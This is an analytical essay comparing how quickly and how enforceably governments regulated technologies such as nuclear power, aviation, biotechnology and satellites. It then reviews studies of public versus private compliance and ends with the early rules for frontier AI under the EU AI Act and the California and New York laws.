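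Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to make rules binding on companies too, but none passed. Many scientists who had supported a pause now lobbied against a law, because new experiments suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The bills' supporters also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules.

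The NIH relaxed its guidelines repeatedly from 1978 onward, and gene splicing has caused no known epidemic. This doesn't show that the guidelines prevented one, since the original fears may have been exaggerated. The guidelines were a condition of funding and proved easy to loosen as evidence accumulated, whereas a statute might have been harder to change.

### Local ordinances and product rules

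Some local governments passed laws where Congress had not. In 1976 Harvard University's plan for a new laboratory alarmed the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which paused the riskier experiments. A review board of residents, none of them specialists in gene splicing, recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. In February 1977 the council made these requirements law for everyone in the city, including companies. Several other towns and the states of New York and Maryland also passed laws.

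The rules did not drive companies away from Cambridge. Biogen, one of the first large biotechnology firms, moved there in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the industry's world centres. Companies may have accepted strict rules because the rules were clear. They also wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the case is weak evidence about industries that can move more easily.

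In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework, which divided biotechnology products among existing regulators instead of proposing a new law. The Food and Drug Administration regulated medicines and food, the Department of Agriculture regulated plants that might be pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides and some microbes. These agencies could punish companies as well as grant holders. That year the Environmental Protection Agency fined Advanced Genetic Sciences $20,000 for injecting genetically altered bacteria into trees on the company's roof in Oakland, California, without permission. But the framework concentrated on products and their release into the environment, and did not cover most private laboratory research.

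### Sverdlovsk

While American scientists were debating weakened bacteria, the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons. It had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons and took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet programme also used gene splicing to develop germs that antibiotics could not kill.

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took hospital records. Two local pathologists hid tissue samples that showed the victims had inhaled the spores. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

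An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed survivors and victims' families. They found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory that day, and that animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Ken Alibek, a former head of the programme's research who emigrated to the United States, said workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the equipment without replacing it.

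The Soviet state could have ordered any safety precaution, but nobody outside could check whether the laboratory followed it. The Sverdlovsk cover-up delayed public learning by 13 years. The case is stronger evidence about secrecy than about state leadership in general, because the government was hiding a treaty violation and also controlled the press and courts. The United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969.

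### Pathogen rules that cover everyone

For a long time, American law let almost anyone possess dangerous germs. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white supremacist connections, bought plague bacteria by mail. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misrepresenting himself to the supplier. Congress responded with rules on transferring listed pathogens, and these took effect in 1997.

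In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. A 2002 law required everyone who held listed pathogens to register, let inspectors in and submit staff to security checks, with heavy fines and possible prison sentences for violations. The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, had sent the letters. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone didn't settle the question. Leung dates the last and most contested phase of biotechnology from 2001.

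| Rule | Year | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | 1976 | Researchers at institutions with NIH money for this work |
| Cambridge ordinance | 1977 | Everyone doing the work in the city |
| Coordinated Framework | 1986 | Makers and testers of certain products |
| Pathogen transfer rules | 1997 | Anyone sending or receiving listed pathogens |
| Pathogen possession rules | 2003 | Anyone holding listed pathogens, including government laboratories |

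National rules that bound every holder of the most dangerous germs came 27 years after the first funding condition. But those rules relied on lists, so they mainly controlled who could have a known pathogen and did less to control experiments that might make a milder one more dangerous.

### The 2025 order on dangerous research

Federal policy on such experiments still applied mostly as a condition of federal funding. This caused confusion in 2022, when researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the Covid-19 virus. An NIH official said the agency should have heard about the experiment in advance. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and did not need federal approval. It did have approval from Boston's public health commission, which regulates laboratories in the city regardless of who funds them.

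President Trump signed an order on biological research on 5 May 2025, a day before a stricter policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect. The order paused federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which could make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease, until officials wrote a new policy. They had 120 days to write it. Researchers who broke the new rules, and their institutions, could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that July, including some on tuberculosis.

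The order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for tracking and limiting research done without federal money, and told them to propose legislation wherever they lacked authority. Both deadlines passed in 2025 without a published policy or strategy. The pause on federally funded work could begin at once because the government controlled its own grants, but limiting private research would probably require an Act of Congress. The same legal gap had existed under the NIH guidelines fifty years earlier.

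Governments can reach laboratories that receive no public funding by regulating their suppliers. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous germ and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for all federally funded institutions to use suppliers that make these checks, as a condition of their funding. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require the suppliers themselves to screen orders, including those from customers without federal funding.

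## The histories compared: speed and enforceability

The six histories suggest that governments write weaker rules for themselves than for companies, but they don't show that state leadership brings safety rules sooner. The table measures both delays from first working use and covers American rules unless it names another place.

| Technology | Leader at first use | Regulatory lag (years) | Years to a separate regulator | Whom the rules bind | Who inspects | Penalties | Who can see the facts |
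|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | State | 10 | 30 | Power stations, but not weapons plants | Outside staff at each plant | Fines, shutdowns | Mostly public |
| Satellites | State | 7 (treaty) | 44, private satellites only | States loosely, firms by licence | Licensing agencies, for firms | Small fines for firms | Mostly public |
| Computing | State | 81 (EU) | 81 (EU) | Makers selling in the EU | National authorities | Large fines, recalls | Mainly the maker |
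| Cryptography | State | No fair figure | None | Exporters | Government reviewers | Prosecution | Often only the state |
| Aviation | Firms, with an army as customer | 15 | 85 | Civil aircraft, few military ones | The FAA, partly through company staff | Fines, lost licences | Public for civil crashes |
| Biotechnology | Firms, using university science | −6 | 0, medicines only | Grant holders and makers of some products | Colleagues, product regulators | Lost grants, fines | Partly public |

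Some of these entries are debatable. Biotechnology's lag of −6 counts the NIH guidelines, which were only a funding condition. Its separate regulator took no time because the Food and Drug Administration already regulated medicines. Cryptography has no fair figure because its main binding rules restricted exports of a protective product.

The 85 years counted for aviation end in 1996, when Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the industry. But the U.S. Code (2011) still required the agency's head to consider "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics", although safety had to come first. On a strict reading, American aviation still has no regulator separate from the promotion of the industry.

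### Does state leadership bring rules sooner?

For the three state-led technologies whose lag could be measured, safety rules came after 7, 10 and 81 years. For the two firm-led ones, the lags were 15 years and minus 6 years, where the negative figure means the rules came before the date from which the lag is counted. The shortest lag was for a firm-led technology and the longest for a state-led one, so it isn't simply true that state-led technologies get safety rules sooner.

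The claim that rules come sooner when states lead holds up better if one sorts the technologies by who led when the first rule arrived. Companies had dominated computing for decades by then, so its 81-year lag would count as a lag under firms. Biotechnology's lag also becomes 21 years if the rule has to bind every holder of the most dangerous germs, including private ones. The lags would then be 15, 21 and 81 years for technologies led by firms, against 7 and 10 for those led by states. Both ways of sorting are defensible, but they give opposite answers.

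State leadership in nuclear power probably helped the US government regulate companies quickly, because it had experience building the technology itself. It took 10 years to write binding rules for companies. The same experience didn't speed up the rules for its own weapons contractors, which took 49 years.

### Moving the starting date

The length of aviation's regulatory lag depends on the starting point. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, according to a comment on *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, a collection of examples on the forum LessWrong. The lag is 15 years if measured from the first military use in 1911, and 12 if measured from 1914, when a small Florida airline sold seats for a few months. If measured from the start of regular passenger service, there was no lag. Western Air Express became one of the first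 American airlines to offer such service on 23 May 1926, three days after the president signed the Act, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020).

Counting from first commercial use instead of first use changes nuclear power's lag from 10 years to minus 3, because the licensing law came before the first significant commercial electricity. Nuclear power's lead over aviation changes from 5 years to 15 if commercial flying began in 1914, or to about 3 if it began in 1926.

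For assessing safety, first use is a better starting point than commercial introduction. In the nuclear case, starting from the commercial date leaves out ten years, including Hanford's 1949 iodine release. The commercial date may still help predict when lawmakers will act, because the public often first encounters a technology then.

### Are the rules weaker when the state leads?

The best evidence comes from comparing public and private operators of the same technology. In four such comparisons, the government's own operations have the looser rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates nuclear power stations, while the Department of Energy oversees the weapons plants it owns. Federal satellites have a longer deadline for leaving low orbit than private ones. Some military flights don't have to broadcast their positions where airliners must. NASA can launch its own rockets without the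 licence that private launches need.

Military secrecy explains part of this, but NASA's shuttle programme was mostly open and still had no outside safety regulator. Some state bodies do face outside regulation. The Tennessee Valley Authority needs the same reactor licences as a company, and government laboratories have to follow the rules on dangerous pathogens.

The claim therefore holds for technologies that a state operates itself, but not for every technology that a state once led. Civilian nuclear power, for example, began under a government monopoly and now has perhaps the strictest safety rules of the six.

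### Electricity and steamboats

Universities still led biotechnology when it got its first rules, so aviation is the only technology in the table that companies led from first use to first rule. Two older industries provide a check on that single case.

Private companies led early electrification in the United States. Arc lamps lit part of Broadway in New York by the end of 1880, and only about four years later, in 1884, a state law ordered electric wires in the largest cities underground. Companies ignored the law and later won injunctions against the city. After several deaths, including that of a lineman electrocuted above a busy street in October 1889, the city began cutting wires down, and much of New York relied on gas and candles for light that New Year.

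New York's fire underwriters moved faster than the city government, publishing wiring standards in 1881. Insurance cost less in buildings that met them. In Britain, where private companies also led, engineers wrote fire-safety rules for electric lighting in 1882. State leadership can't explain those rules, because a public corporation didn't begin building the national grid until more than forty years later.

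Federal regulation of steamboats took much longer. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, dates the first commercial success to Robert Fulton's *Clermont* in 1807 and the first federal safety law to 1838, a lag of 31 years. The 1838 Act required inspections but didn't define a safe boiler, and it called for "suitable" lifeboats without specifying how many. Local judges appointed the inspectors but couldn't choose anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats, which ruled out many of the people who understood the boats.

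An 1852 law required boiler tests and licenses for steamboat pilots and engineers, but left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, killing an estimated 1,700. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871, 64 years after the steamboat *Clermont* began commercial service.

Safety rules lagged by 4 years for electricity, 15 for aviation and 31 for steamboats, although firms led all three industries. The two shortest lags for state-led technologies, 7 and 10 years, fall within that range, so knowing whether states or firms led would not have helped much in predicting how long rules would take.

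### What six famous cases can't settle

The table has only five usable lags, so even a perfect pattern would be weak evidence, and the actual pattern is much less tidy. There are ten ways to choose two technologies from five, so the two firm-led technologies would have the two longest lags one time in ten by chance alone.

More cases would help only if they were not chosen for being dramatic. People remember technologies that caused disasters or political fights, and those events also affect regulation. A technology that got sensible rules early and then hurt nobody is unlikely to be included. The six cases are also not independent, since satellites inherited rules from aircraft and most of the evidence comes from one country in one century.

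A history is still only one case, however many papers study it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that look to the early nuclear age for lessons about AI. Several of these studies draw warnings from the failed Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control.

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried to choose cases more systematically, because earlier researchers had mostly relied on intuition. They scored US federal agencies on five measures:

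- how many restrictions their rules contain
- the share of staff with doctorates
- large fines on big companies
- how often their rules mention risk assessment
- how often their rules mention assessing uncertainty

The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest, at nearly twice the score of the second-place Federal Reserve. Six of the 16 regulators in the top 5% oversee finance. The six histories here include neither banking nor air pollution, so choosing histories for their fame can leave out highly relevant precedents.

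The fines measure is little help in judging whether states enforce rules weakly at weapons plants, because it counts only fines on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The FAA scored in the 78th percentile, the NRC in the 48th and the Department of Energy, which regulates its own weapons plants, in the 16th. But the NRC can shut a reactor without fining anyone, and the Department of Energy's highest-scoring regulation concerns the energy efficiency of household products.

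Anderson-Samways and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a definitive ranking. They also tried to measure each agency's attention to rare catastrophes, which was probably the measure most relevant to advanced AI, but discarded the data because the results weren't valid.

### Other explanations

Visible accidents explain many changes in the law. The 1852 steamboat Act passed 33 days after the *Henry Clay* was wrecked near New York, killing at least 70 people. That is very little time to draft such a detailed law, so the wreck may have sped up work already under way.

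High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, is a modern example. It grew rapidly from about 2005, according to *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules to pause trading in a share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. The commission could act quickly because it already had authority over the exchanges.

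But accidents are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety rules. Nuclear licensing and the gene-splicing guidelines came before any public disaster, while the Morris worm led to no law regulating software makers. Accidents seem more likely to tighten existing rules than to start new ones.

Whether a technology involves physical assets best explains which rules could be enforced, from reactor licensing to the failed encryption controls. It doesn't always explain how quickly rules came. Steamboats are about as easy to find as reactors, but their first safety law took three times as long.

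Industry demand helps to explain aviation's rules, and scientists' own worries help to explain those for gene splicing. The motives for seeking rules aren't always public-spirited. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used electrical deaths in New York to argue for banning his rivals' alternating current. Gas companies also played up the danger of electric light. Officials who act on an industry's request may end up protecting one firm from another.

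War is the hardest explanation to separate from state leadership, because all four state-led technologies in the table grew out of the Second World War or the Cold War. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) shows that the same Cold War fears that led to nuclear secrecy later led Congress to admit companies, which brought the licensing rules. A peacetime state project of similar importance would be a better test, but the table has none.

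### Vermeer's comparison

Vermeer sorts technologies by their characteristics instead of by who built them. His RAND study covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, but also because they differed from one another.

| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | Dual use | High barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets |
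|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

One of his three themes is that rules depend on lasting agreement about norms. Gene splicing researchers had that agreement in the 1970s, but it soon broke down in cryptography, and later in genetic research too. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite official rules and public warnings. Other researchers had known about the work and hadn't stopped it.

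Rules are also easier to enforce on physical assets than on knowledge. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on fuel, tests and missiles, because nobody can take back a leaked secret.

The third is partnership between government and the private sector. The US government paid for much of the early internet, let researchers design it, and handed the main network to private operators in 1995. This encouraged invention, but the government gave up some control. The body that sets internet standards later refused a US request to change them to make it easier for officials to lawfully intercept messages.

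Vermeer calls the early internet perhaps the best case of private-sector leadership, but his definition of failure makes that verdict easier to reach. He counts a governance failure only when somebody breaches existing controls and causes harm, so a technology with hardly any controls is unlikely to count as a failure, however insecure it is. He also leaves biological weapons out of genetic engineering, which is why the technology isn't marked as dual use in the table. The Soviet weapons programme used gene splicing, and including it would make the history of genetic engineering look much less successful.

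He describes three possible situations for AI. If dangerous systems need scarce resources and equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear controls are a useful model, perhaps with an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. If AI turns out to pose little danger, private bodies could set standards as they do for the internet. If dangerous systems become cheap to build, he prefers the genetic engineering model, in which trusted institutions help researchers agree on limits. He doubts that a pause can work without such agreement, and notes that many signatories of a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments ignored it.

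None of these recommendations depends directly on whether a state or a company builds the AI. Vermeer warns against expecting any one country to keep a monopoly, since the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949. Different categories of his can apply to the same AI system at different times. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but once someone publishes or steals the model's weights, controlling the copies becomes much more like controlling encryption software.

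## Do public or private operators obey the same rule better?

In several of the histories, the government wrote looser rules for its own operations than for companies. Whether public or private operators obey the same rule better is a separate question, which researchers can study using thousands of facilities instead of six technologies.

Pollution and safety laws often cover public and private operators that do nearly identical work. For example, a town and a company can each run a water utility under the same limits on arsenic, and federal records list the violations of both. These records can show how operators behave under an existing law, but not whether a government that led a technology would have passed that law. They also mostly concern familiar equipment that inspectors understand and are allowed to examine, so they are a poor guide to a secret project working on something new.

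### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments*, a 2015 article by the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro in the *American Journal of Political Science*, compared how well public and private operators obeyed two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, it used records of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it used records from 2010 to 2013 of 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

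Konisky and Teodoro chose these industries because public and private facilities in them do much the same job. A comparison of a city's incinerator with a company's aluminium smelter would mostly reflect differences between the industries rather than between the owners. They used regression to separate the effect of ownership from other factors. For power plants and hospitals, these factors included the facility's size, past inspections and violations, and local poverty and unemployment. For water utilities, these factors included the system's size and age and whether its water came from underground. They also controlled for differences between states and between years.

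| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Size of the gap | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the air law | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point | Yes |
| High-priority violation of the air law | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Health violations of the water law | 14% more | 0.02 a year per utility | Yes |
| Monitoring violations of the water law | 29% more | 0.18 a year per utility | Yes |
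| Any sanction, among violators of the air law | 1% less likely | Under 1 percentage point | No |
| A fine, among violators of the air law | 20% less likely | About 5 percentage points | Yes |
| Formal action, among violators of the water law | 3% less likely | About 3 percentage points | No |

Some of these gaps sound larger than they are because the percentages are relative. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance, so a 9% increase means roughly one more violator per hundred facilities. High-priority violations, which are usually failures to meet pollution standards, occurred at about 5%, so a 20% gap there also means about one more per hundred.

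The air results are also fragile. The 9% gap is barely statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro repeated the analysis with every kind of facility that reports to the federal government, public ones still did slightly worse, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They attribute this to the wide variety of facilities in the larger group.

The water results are more convincing, especially for monitoring. A health violation can result from a dirty river, which managers may be unable to help. A monitoring violation usually means that staff missed a test, analysed a sample badly or failed to tell the public about a problem. Managers have much more control over these failures, and public utilities did worst on them. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, published in 2008, concluded that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and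 Teodoro argue that its detailed results are broadly consistent with theirs.

### Why public operators might comply less

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to politics. Suppose a water utility needs a $5 million filter to meet a new limit. A private utility can ask the state's price regulator to let it charge customers more, and the regulator decides through a set legal procedure. The manager of a town's utility has to persuade elected councillors to raise water bills, perhaps just before an election, which makes the same filter harder to pay for.

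A public body may also have less to lose by breaking the rule. It pays fines with public money. A company that pollutes can lose customers and investors, but a town's water utility usually keeps its customers because they have no other supplier. Regulators also cannot credibly threaten to close an essential service; Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

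A public body can also ask politicians to overrule the regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power corporation, resisted two environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, and then Congress exempted the dam. Regulators who expect to lose such a fight have less reason to start one. They may also sympathise with fellow public servants who are short of money.

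Public facilities had more violations and fewer fines, as this theory predicts, but the data don't measure political pressure directly. Sovereign immunity, which shields federal agencies from many penalties, can't explain much of the gap, because only 137 of the 4,329 public facilities were federal and most belonged to local governments.

The percentages may not apply to a national technology project. A federal project with a large budget would not have to ask a town council for money, so one cause of poor compliance would be weaker. But it would have far more powerful allies than a town's water manager has, and they could help it avoid following the rules.

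Using similar reasoning, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal wrote in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". Konisky was more cautious about his own results. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, he said that privatisation could be a solution but could also reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. The policy brief *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015) lists other possible remedies, including subsidies to help public bodies comply, stronger political leadership within those bodies and different incentives for regulators.

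### Whether punishment changes behaviour

Two economists, Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson, found that punishing public bodies is effective under the Clean Water Act, which limits what facilities discharge into rivers and other waters. That would be unexpected if fines meant little to public bodies. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their work, which followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states, month by month, from September 1997 to January 2016. The public group consisted of 1,346 municipal sewage works and 441 other facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants.

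Government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took enforcement action against them, while private facilities showed no measurable change. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that managers of public facilities may have motives other than money. For instance, a sewage manager whose plant gets an official warning may have to explain it to the mayor and the local newspaper, even if the fine is trivial.

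The result doesn't mean that private firms ignore the law. Many may already do what they think will keep them out of trouble, so they learn nothing new from another penalty. The penalties may also have been too small to matter to them. In either case, the study is good evidence that enforcement is not wasted on public bodies.

Municipal sewage works exceeded their pollution limits more often than private facilities did, but the other government facilities studied exceeded theirs less often. Sewage works have to treat whatever sewage and stormwater reach them, and Earnhart and Jacobson think factors beyond the managers' control explain some of their violations. Sewage works were also more diligent than private facilities about reporting violations, whereas the public utilities in Konisky and Teodoro's data were worse at monitoring and reporting.

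Regulators acted against sewage works more often than against private facilities, and paid less attention to other government facilities. This only partly conflicts with Konisky and Teodoro's finding that regulators were lenient toward public facilities. They compared punishments among facilities that had already broken the law, while sewage works may have received more punishments because they committed more violations. Public bodies differ so much that neither study supports a general rule that governments comply worse.

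### Chinese coal mines

China's large state-owned coal mines had a much better safety record than its smaller mines. In 2004, the official death rate was 0.93 per million tonnes of coal in the largest state-owned mines, 2.77 in smaller mines owned by local governments, and 5.87 in township and village mines, many of them privately run. According to the record of a U.S. congressional hearing late that year, the central government had some control over safety in the large state mines but virtually none in the small private ones, where most fatal accidents happened.

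The sixfold gap exaggerates the effect of ownership. It comes from simple averages, without the adjustments that Konisky and Teodoro made for differences between facilities. Large mines had better machines and needed fewer workers per tonne of coal, so they would have had fewer deaths per tonne even if every miner had faced the same risk of dying.

The official counts were also unreliable. A Chinese expert cited in the hearing record estimated 12 deaths per million tonnes nationwide, three or four times the official rate. If that was even roughly right, mines were hiding most of their deaths, and nobody can know exactly how the different kinds of mine compared.

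The small mines were also less separate from the state than the word "private" suggests. *Bone and Blood*, by the labour-rights group China Labour Bulletin, describes a "tangled web of collusion" between mine owners and local officials. An official with a financial stake in a mine has the same conflict of interest as an agency that both promotes and regulates a technology, even though the government doesn't own the mine.

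State-owned mines had disasters too. In November 2004 a gas explosion at Chenjiashan, a state-owned mine in Shaanxi province, killed 166 miners. The large mines' main advantage was probably that inspectors could find and visit them and hold their managers responsible for accidents, which was much harder at thousands of small mines with local protectors.

The government later overhauled its inspection system. Wang's *Regulating Death at Coalmines* describes the change as the growth of a new "regulatory state", which controls industry through standards, monitoring and enforcement. Officials also closed thousands of small mines. Officially recorded mining deaths fell from about 7,000 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, although better equipment also helped.

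### American reactors after a change of owner

Comparing the same plant before and after a sale is a better test than comparing simple averages. Until the late 1990s, American power reactors belonged to utilities with regulated prices. Those prices roughly covered costs, so a utility lost relatively little if a reactor stood idle. As many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

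*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that weren't. If malfunctions had fallen by 30% at the first group and 20% at the second, this method would attribute only the difference to the sales. It removes the effect of anything that improved safety at every reactor, such as a new national rule.

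Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse and may have improved. The reactors had fewer fires, fewer of the sudden power changes that indicate a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other economists had found that the same sales raised output by about 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the owners did not achieve these safety results by running the reactors less.

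Hausman's explanation is that a reactor costs little to run once built, so every day of operation was very profitable at market prices. An owner who skipped maintenance risked a long shutdown. In an article for general readers, Hausman (2014) warned that this incentive works only if a strict regulator can close unsafe plants. The incentive may also fail at a plant about to close, because the owner has few future profits to protect. Owners' limited liability for a catastrophe weakens it further. Nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

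Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later tried to replicate the analysis and raised several issues, which Hausman addressed in *Comment* (2019). There is therefore stronger evidence that safety didn't collapse after the sales than that it improved.

The sales are also weak evidence about state ownership, because nearly all the sellers were private companies. One exception was the New York Power Authority, a state body that sold two reactors in 2000, but two reactors are too few to show much about such rare events. At most plants, the change was in how the owner earned money. The results suggest that a private operator's behaviour depends heavily on whether an accident would cost it more than the precautions.

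### Clearing dead satellites from orbit

With satellites, the comparison can include armed forces. Under international guidelines, a satellite should leave low orbit within 25 years of finishing its mission. The European Space Agency (ESA) checks compliance every year by tracking satellites and calculating how long each one will stay in orbit. This method doesn't rely on owners' reports, so it is especially useful for military satellites, whose owners might not answer.

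Commercial operators cleared their satellites better than military operators did, according to a summary of ESA's 2023 report by Kratos (2023), a company that sells satellite equipment. ESA's latest report, from May 2026, again charts compliance for civil, commercial, defence and amateur satellites, but gives no percentages for these groups. Its figures by weight suggest that much of the commercial lead may not come from obeying the rule better. The table covers satellites whose missions ended between 2020 and 2024 and includes the stricter five-year limit that ESA now applies to its own projects.

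| Weight of satellite | Met the 25-year limit | Met a five-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

Smaller satellites mostly comply because they work in low orbits, where drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings them down. The same is true of large commercial networks, and ESA (2026) calculates that almost 90% of their satellites would meet the 25-year limit through drag alone. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest network, flies low enough to do so. A heavy military satellite in a higher orbit needs fuel and a deliberate manoeuvre to meet the limit. A fair comparison would match military and commercial satellites by weight and altitude, which the published figures don't do.

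ESA's figures cover satellites worldwide, which are not all subject to the same law, and the international guidelines are not binding. A difference between military and commercial satellites could therefore partly reflect which countries own them.

Some commercial operators go beyond the guidelines. For 51% of satellites of 100 to 1,000 kg, a group dominated by large networks, operators acted to bring them down sooner even though their orbits already met the 25-year limit. A company with thousands of satellites at similar heights has a strong reason to remove the dead ones, since they could hit those still earning money.

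## How frontier AI is being governed while firms build it

Nobody can yet compare how well public and private AI developers obey the same safety rule, because the rules are new and nearly all the developers are companies. But the first rules for frontier AI can already be assessed with the dates and tests used for older technologies. By those measures, the rules came quickly, though they provide for little inspection and leave out much of what happens before a model's release.

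### A lag of about five years

The best starting date is 2020. That June, OpenAI began letting outside companies use GPT-3, a language model that could do many kinds of task, and by March 2021 more than 300 applications relied on it. Starting with the more familiar release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would leave out this earlier use, just as dating nuclear power from when the public first got electricity from it would leave out years of earlier use.

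| Rule | Took effect | Lag from 2020 (years) | Lag from ChatGPT (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI | 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| California's frontier AI law | 2026 | 6 | 4 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2027 | 7 | 5 |

China requires a security assessment before companies offer some AI services to the public, but its measures are largely about controlling what chatbots say. President Biden's 2023 order, which required American companies to report their safety tests, came just as early but lasted less than 15 months. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The EU AI Act is the fairest end point because it contains the first lasting rules aimed at the dangers of the models themselves.

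Five years is shorter than the lag for satellites, nuclear power or aviation. Frontier AI is therefore another firm-led technology that got rules early, which further weakens the claim that state leadership brings rules sooner. The rules came early partly because the European Commission had already proposed the Act in 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring, so lawmakers could add duties for general-purpose models during negotiations.

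The figure depends on treating frontier AI as a new technology. The lag would be 45 years if counted from 1980, when Digital Equipment was already using an AI program called XCON to configure customers' computer orders. But XCON followed rules that people had written for one task, and it had none of the dangers these laws address.

### What the laws require

| Test | EU AI Act | California | New York |
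|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule binds | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Who inspects | The Commission's AI Office | Nobody routinely | A new state office, which mostly reviews what companies file |
| What penalty follows | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
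| Who can see the facts | Mainly the AI Office | The public sees safety plans, and state officials see incident reports | Much the same as in California |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every developer must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, but not these dates.

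The AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the inspectors. It can demand documents, test a model itself or send in outside experts, and the European Commission can order a model off the European market. But the Office isn't strictly a separate regulator, because it is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI and helps pay for large computing sites. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a worse conflict of this kind because it also built reactors.

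The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could cause serious harm with an experimental model and argue that the Act did not yet apply. The US Coordinated Framework for biotechnology had a similar gap.

California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates more of what developers do internally. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The law bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general, who has no role in promoting AI, enforces the law with lawyers but has no resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

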